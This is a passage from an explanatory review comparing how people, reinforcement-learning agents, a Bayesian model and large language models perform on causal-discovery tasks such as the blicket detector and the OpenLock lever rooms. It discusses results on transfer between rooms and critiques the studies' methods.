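GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally remain below the "top" humans when both causes are needed. However, they selected this group from people who had got everything right, so no model could have beaten it on accuracy. The number of tests used is a fairer comparison. When both causes were needed, the top humans used 8.5 tests on average, GPT-5 used 10.4 in its successful attempts, and successful adults in general used 11.2. Most of the other models did much worse than people under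 this rule. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which used a similar task, the LLMs that succeeded more often were less inclined to choose tests that would merely confirm their current guess.

People also found the task harder when they could not choose the tests. Other adults watched the results of someone else's tests, much as an ACRE test-taker does. When both causes were needed, 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of those who had done the testing.

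Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) found in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the standard blicket task every time, under both rules, though they had told it in advance that the rule would be one of the two. They report that in 2022, LLMs such as GPT-3 could not work out causes from a set of observations. Sonnet 4.5 needed no special training on thousands of blicket problems, so the argument about practice is weaker against LLMs than against Aloe. The argument still applies in part, because an LLM's vast training text may well include descriptions of blicket experiments.

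They then made the task harder by secretly changing the rule partway through. At first A and B together turned on the machine, but after three successes only C did. Sonnet 4.5 gave the right final answer in 96 of 110 attempts. In 12 of the 14 failures, it had answered before seeing any result under the new rule, so it couldn't have known about the change. When it had seen at least one such result, it was right in 79 of 81 cases. These results fit poorly with Alderete and colleagues' claim that current AI agents cannot revise the kinds of explanation they consider.

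Sonnet 4.5 had more trouble when the new rule required three objects together. It was right in 80% of the attempts in which it had seen evidence of the change. That rose to 100% when it had an explicit plan of investigation and a monitor that warned it when an established rule had stopped working. But when the machine responded to the right objects only 70% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 solved about three-quarters of the problems with or without this extra structure. ACRE doesn't test this kind of unreliability, because its machine always responds to the right objects.

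## OpenLock: does learning in one room carry over to the next?

Unlike ACRE, which supplies the trials and whose problems are separate, OpenLock lets players choose every action, and what they learn in one room may help them in the next. In *Human Causal Transfer*, Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues (2018) built OpenLock to test whether people and RL agents carry a causal structure from room to room.

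### Seven levers and a door

A room contains a door and a robot arm surrounded by seven levers. The player clicks a lever to make the arm push or pull it. Each attempt allows three actions, just enough to move two levers and push the door, and then the room resets. The player has 30 attempts to find every combination that opens the door, and a display shows how many combinations and attempts remain. Only the grey levers matter because the white ones never move, but players have to discover this.

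In a common-cause (CC) room, one grey lever frees all the others, and any of those unlocks the door. In a common-effect (CE) room, any of several grey levers frees the same final lever, which unlocks the door. If the grey levers are A, B, C and D, the solutions are as follows, each ending with a push on the door:

| Structure | First solution | Second solution | Third solution |
|---|---|---|---|
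| CC | A, then B | A, then C | A, then D |
| CE | A, then D | B, then D | C, then D |

Rooms with three grey levers work the same way but have only two solutions. Players have to find all the solutions because a single one, such as A then D, fits either structure. The grey levers sit in different places in each room, so memorising "upper left, then lower right" in one room doesn't help in the next.

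### What people carried over

Edmonds and colleagues tested 240 UCLA students in six groups of 40. Two groups went through five four-lever rooms, either all CC or all CE. The other four groups practised in six three-lever rooms and then faced one four-lever room, which had either the structure they had practised or the other one. The researchers excluded 15 more people who did not complete any room, so the results describe only people who could complete at least one.

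The students needed fewer attempts as they went on, but this could simply mean that they had learned to ignore the white levers. In the final room, students who had practised on that room's structure needed fewer attempts than those who had practised on the other one, for both CC and CE. All of them had had the same chance to learn about white levers, so the difference must come from something about the structure.

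### The RL agents

The 2018 study tested only one RL algorithm, which got worse at four-lever rooms the longer it trained. Edmonds, Ma and colleagues tested six in *Theory-based Causal Transfer* (2019). These agents learned nothing useful under the same conditions as people, so the researchers allowed them 700 attempts per room and 200 passes through the six practice rooms, followed by 200 passes through five four-lever rooms. The agents also received the state of the room as 16 ones and zeros, so they did not have to interpret pictures.

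For comparison, other copies of each agent trained on the four-lever rooms from the start. If practice had taught an agent the structure, it should have beaten its unpractised copy. Edmonds and colleagues report the opposite, negative transfer, in every case except A2C in CC rooms. The supplement to the 2020 version of *Theory-based Causal Transfer* gives the average number of attempts per four-lever room at the end of training:

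| Algorithm | CC, no practice | CC, after practice | CE, no practice | CE, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 696 | 699 | 698 | 694 |
| DQN-PE | 691 | 700 | 700 | 698 |
| A2C | 27 | 30 | 30 | 657 |
| TRPO | 7 | 658 | 36 | 511 |
| PPO | 9 | 77 | 121 | 700 |
| MAML | 611 | 511 | 364 | 402 |

The two versions of DQN stayed close to the limit of 700 throughout. They had learned almost nothing in the practice rooms, so they had little to transfer. A2C's positive transfer is doubtful. The supplement's more detailed list gives it 25 attempts after practice, a small improvement on 27, but the summary figure is 30. MAML, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks, improved in CC rooms, although its practice had also included four-lever rooms.

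TRPO and PPO provide the real evidence that practice on simpler rooms did harm. Both became good at CC rooms when they trained on them from scratch, but TRPO could barely solve them after practice on simpler ones. The size of the effect depended heavily on the rewards, so the results reflect how the agents were tuned as much as what they could represent. The figures above come from a scheme that rewarded only new solutions. When the researchers added a penalty for pushing a lever that would not move, the harm to PPO almost vanished: it needed 7.1 attempts in CC rooms without practice and 7.3 with it. Under a scheme with bonuses for partly correct attempts, practice reduced A2C's attempts from 491 to 60.

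Unlike human players, the agents also had no memory of earlier attempts. Their networks received only the current state of the room, so they could adapt only through gradual changes to their weights. The 2018 study had already noted that a good player must remember which solutions it has found, and it recommended testing agents with memory, but none of the six agents had any. TRPO may well have memorised the six practice rooms after 200 passes and then kept repeating actions that no longer worked.

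### A model that starts with the structures

Edmonds and colleagues set these agents against a Bayesian model, a program that assigns probabilities to hypotheses and revises them as evidence comes in. It works in five steps:

1. It starts with three general patterns: a single chain, CC and CE. After each room, it raises the probability of the patterns that most resemble the solutions it found.
2. It lists the possible structures of the right size for the current room. The more changes it takes to turn a general pattern into a given structure, the less probable that structure is.
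3. It fills each structure with actual levers in every possible way and keeps only the versions that contain the solutions found so far.
4. Separately, it learns which colours, positions and actions tend to go with a change in the room. This is how it discovers that grey levers move and white ones do not.
5. It combines the two kinds of evidence and picks the most probable action that could still lead to an open door. If a sequence of actions has no effect, it deletes every hypothesis containing that sequence.

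The rule in the second step is:

P(structure | pattern) = e^(−*D*) / *Z*

Here *D* is the number of changes needed, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The fifth step multiplies two quantities:

P(action step | evidence) ∝ P(change | colour, position, action) × P(step | probable structures)

The first quantity is learning by association, which Zhu's group considers insufficient by itself. The second adds the abstract structure.

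The model was given each room once, with 30 attempts, as people were, and it improved from room to room. CE was harder than CC for both the model and people. Edmonds and colleagues call the model's results "qualitatively and quantitatively similar" to people's, which slightly overstates the match, because practice on the same structure helped people in both CE and CC rooms but made no significant difference to the model in CC rooms. The structural part of the model still clearly contributed. When the researchers switched it off, the model needed more attempts, and it no longer mattered which structure it had practised on.

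One objection to this comparison is that the researchers gave the model the right kinds of structure in advance. The model started with the common-cause and common-effect structures and only had to work out which one a lock had. The researchers also programmed in the number of solutions to look for and the assumption that the same actions always have the same results. The RL agents received none of this. PrAE's built-in rules gave it a similar advantage on RAVEN. The comparison shows that a learner with suitable structural assumptions can transfer what it learns after a few rooms, but not that a learner without those assumptions could never acquire them.

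Edmonds and colleagues acknowledge part of this. Their program lists every hypothesis in advance, which quickly becomes unmanageable as problems get larger. They propose future versions that would generate hypotheses as they go.

### Can six algorithms stand for a paradigm?

From these results, Edmonds and colleagues conclude that current RL methods of this type "lack the necessary learning mechanisms" for general representations of structured tasks. The 2020 essay extended the criticism to all current machine learning. But ten months before the six-algorithm comparison appeared, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues had published contrary evidence in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), for which they trained an RL agent with memory on thousands of different causal diagrams.

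Each of their problems had a new diagram of five variables, one of them hidden, which could raise or lower one another. In the main version, the agent ran four experiments, each time setting one variable to a fixed high value and seeing what happened to the others. After these experiments, the environment forced one variable to a low value, and the agent had to pick the variable that would be highest. Training slowly adjusted the network's weights based on the rewards for these choices. Within a single problem, the network could also use its memory to learn from the four experiments, even after the researchers froze the weights.

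Dasgupta and colleagues tested the agent on 408 diagrams whose structures had never appeared in training. A version that could only observe, but could choose informative observations, earned more than the best possible player using correlations alone. Its advantage appeared only where causal reasoning and correlation gave different answers. The version that could intervene did better still when the hidden variable influenced the one that the environment later forced. It also chose useful experiments, earning more than an agent that experimented at random.

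The training method was closely related to A2C, so learning from reward does not by itself rule out causal reasoning. Memory and varied practice seem to matter more. The agent did not learn from small data, since it needed ten million training steps on problems of the same general kind, and its variables were just a few numbers. This result is much like Aloe's success on ACRE.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team later took the approach much further in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which describes AdA, an RL agent that moves around a simulated 3D world with a first-person view. The world has hidden rules, such as that a yellow sphere and a black cube vanish when they come close together, leaving a purple cube. The training program had more than 10^40 possible tasks to draw on and kept selecting ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for AdA. On new tasks,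 AdA experimented, found out which objects to combine and improved its solution within minutes, without any change to its weights. It adapted about as fast as trained human players.

AdA could use attention to look back over its earlier experience, and versions with an ordinary recurrent memory failed to adapt. Neither AdA nor Dasgupta and colleagues' agent played OpenLock, so nobody knows how they would have done. But their results make it very hard to treat six agents without memory, trained on a handful of rooms, as representative of a whole paradigm.

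### Language models in the same rooms

In April 2026, Xiang, Zhu and their colleagues tested four LLMs on OpenLock: GPT-5.2, Claude-4.5-Sonnet, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They ran each model about 30 times on each structure in four-lever rooms. In the main experiment, the model received a text description of the room's state and a record of everything it had tried. In a second experiment, the prompt also listed all three solutions to another room with the same structure but different lever positions. The figures for people come from the 2018 study, where people in the transfer condition had practiced in three-lever rooms.

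| | Average attempts without prior solutions or practice | With prior solutions or practice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.66 | 13.85 | −33% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.08 | 7.33 | −19% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.74 | 12.92 | −18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.35 | 17.32 | −10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.77 | 17.43 | +11% |

Only the improvements for people and Gemini were statistically significant. Gemini also solved every room, while 65% of people found all three solutions without practice.

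Xiang and colleagues focus mainly on the number of attempts needed to find the first solution. Practice reduced this from 8.97 to 4.99 for people, but no model found its first solution significantly faster after reading the solutions to another room. Gemini and DeepSeek became faster only at finding the second solution. Xiang and colleagues infer that people use an abstract structure as soon as they enter a room, whereas models must first connect it to that room's levers. They conclude that the gap between people and current AI is "not merely quantitative, but qualitative".

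### Is the gap qualitative?

Given prior solutions, both Gemini and Claude needed fewer total attempts than practised people, though Claude's lead is small enough that it could be due to chance. Gemini had less room to improve because, without any help, it found its first solution in 4.75 attempts on average, slightly fewer than people needed after practice.

The number of attempts a player needs to find the first solution is also a poor measure of what they know about structure. With seven levers there are 42 ordered pairs of different levers, and three of them open the door. A player who tries pairs at random, without repeating any, finds the first solution after (42 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 10.75 attempts on average. Knowing that the room is CC or CE helps very little in choosing which levers to try. Knowing that only grey levers matter helps much more, because it leaves 12 pairs, and random search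 among those takes (12 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 3.25 attempts on average.

People had six rooms to learn about the grey levers, and learning about them alone would more than explain their drop from 8.97 attempts to 4.99. The models had only a written list of solutions. The example that Xiang and colleagues give names the levers by position ("LOWERLEFT", "UPPERLEFT") without mentioning their colours, so a model could hardly learn from such a list which colour to look for.

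Knowing the structure becomes useful once the player has found one solution. Suppose that A then D has opened the door. A player who knows which levers are grey, but not the structure, has four plausible candidates for the next attempt. In a CC room the right ones are A then B and A then C, and in a CE room they are B then D and C then D. A player choosing blindly among the four would need about 1.7 attempts on average, while one who knows the structure needs only one. Prior solutions reduced the attempts Gemini needed for the second solution from 3.30 to 1.13. This is close to perfect and is good evidence that Gemini learned the structure in one room and applied it to another with different levers. The evidence for the other models is much weaker or absent.

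A fairer version of the 2026 study would have let the models play through the practice rooms, as people did, and given some models solutions from a room with the *other* structure. That comparison supplied the best evidence about people in 2018. Xiang and colleagues also write that the gap is "not a matter of scale or data", but they did not vary either one. They suggest closing it with a training programme that rewards transfer between rooms that look different, which would change the data.

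### Pictures and the two structures

The models had more trouble with images. When Xiang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 only images of the room, its success rate fell from 100% to 39% in CC rooms and from 67% to 10% in CE rooms. Adding images to the text also made GPT-5.2 and Gemini slower. Xiang and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on symbols and treat visual details as distractions.

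This fits GPT-5.2 well but not the other two models that could take images. Claude did worse with images alone, but its success rate rose when it had both images and text, from 68% to 87% in CC rooms and from 87% to 93% in CE rooms. Gemini solved every room from images alone, the version closest to the human task, in an average of 10.0 attempts for CC and 12.3 for CE. People, who also saw the room as a picture, needed 19.4 and 22.0.

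The models also differed in which structure they handled better. GPT-5.2 and Gemini did better in CC rooms, while Claude solved more CE rooms. Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference for people and suggest that the models picked up biases from their training text. But the 2019 paper reports that CE was harder for people, the RL agents and the Bayesian model. Both statements about people are consistent with the human data. In 2018, the difference between structures fell just short of significance across the five four-lever rooms, but was significant in the fifth room and in the transfer room. People showed no such difference in the three-lever practice rooms.

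The task itself may explain the pattern. With four grey levers, a random pair succeeds one time in four under either structure, but the feedback differs. In a CC room, only one grey lever moves at first, and once it has moved, any other grey lever will unlock the door. In a CE room, three of the four move at first, and the player still has to find the one lever that they free. Edmonds and colleagues suggested this kind of explanation for people but had not tested it. It would explain the GPT-5.2 and Gemini results equally well, without assuming any bias from text, and leave only Claude's unexplained.

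Nobody appears to have published OpenLock results for newer models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a related test, a set of unfamiliar games in which players must carry what they learn from one level to the next. The games also require planning and adaptation, so an overall score would not show whether a model had transferred a causal structure.
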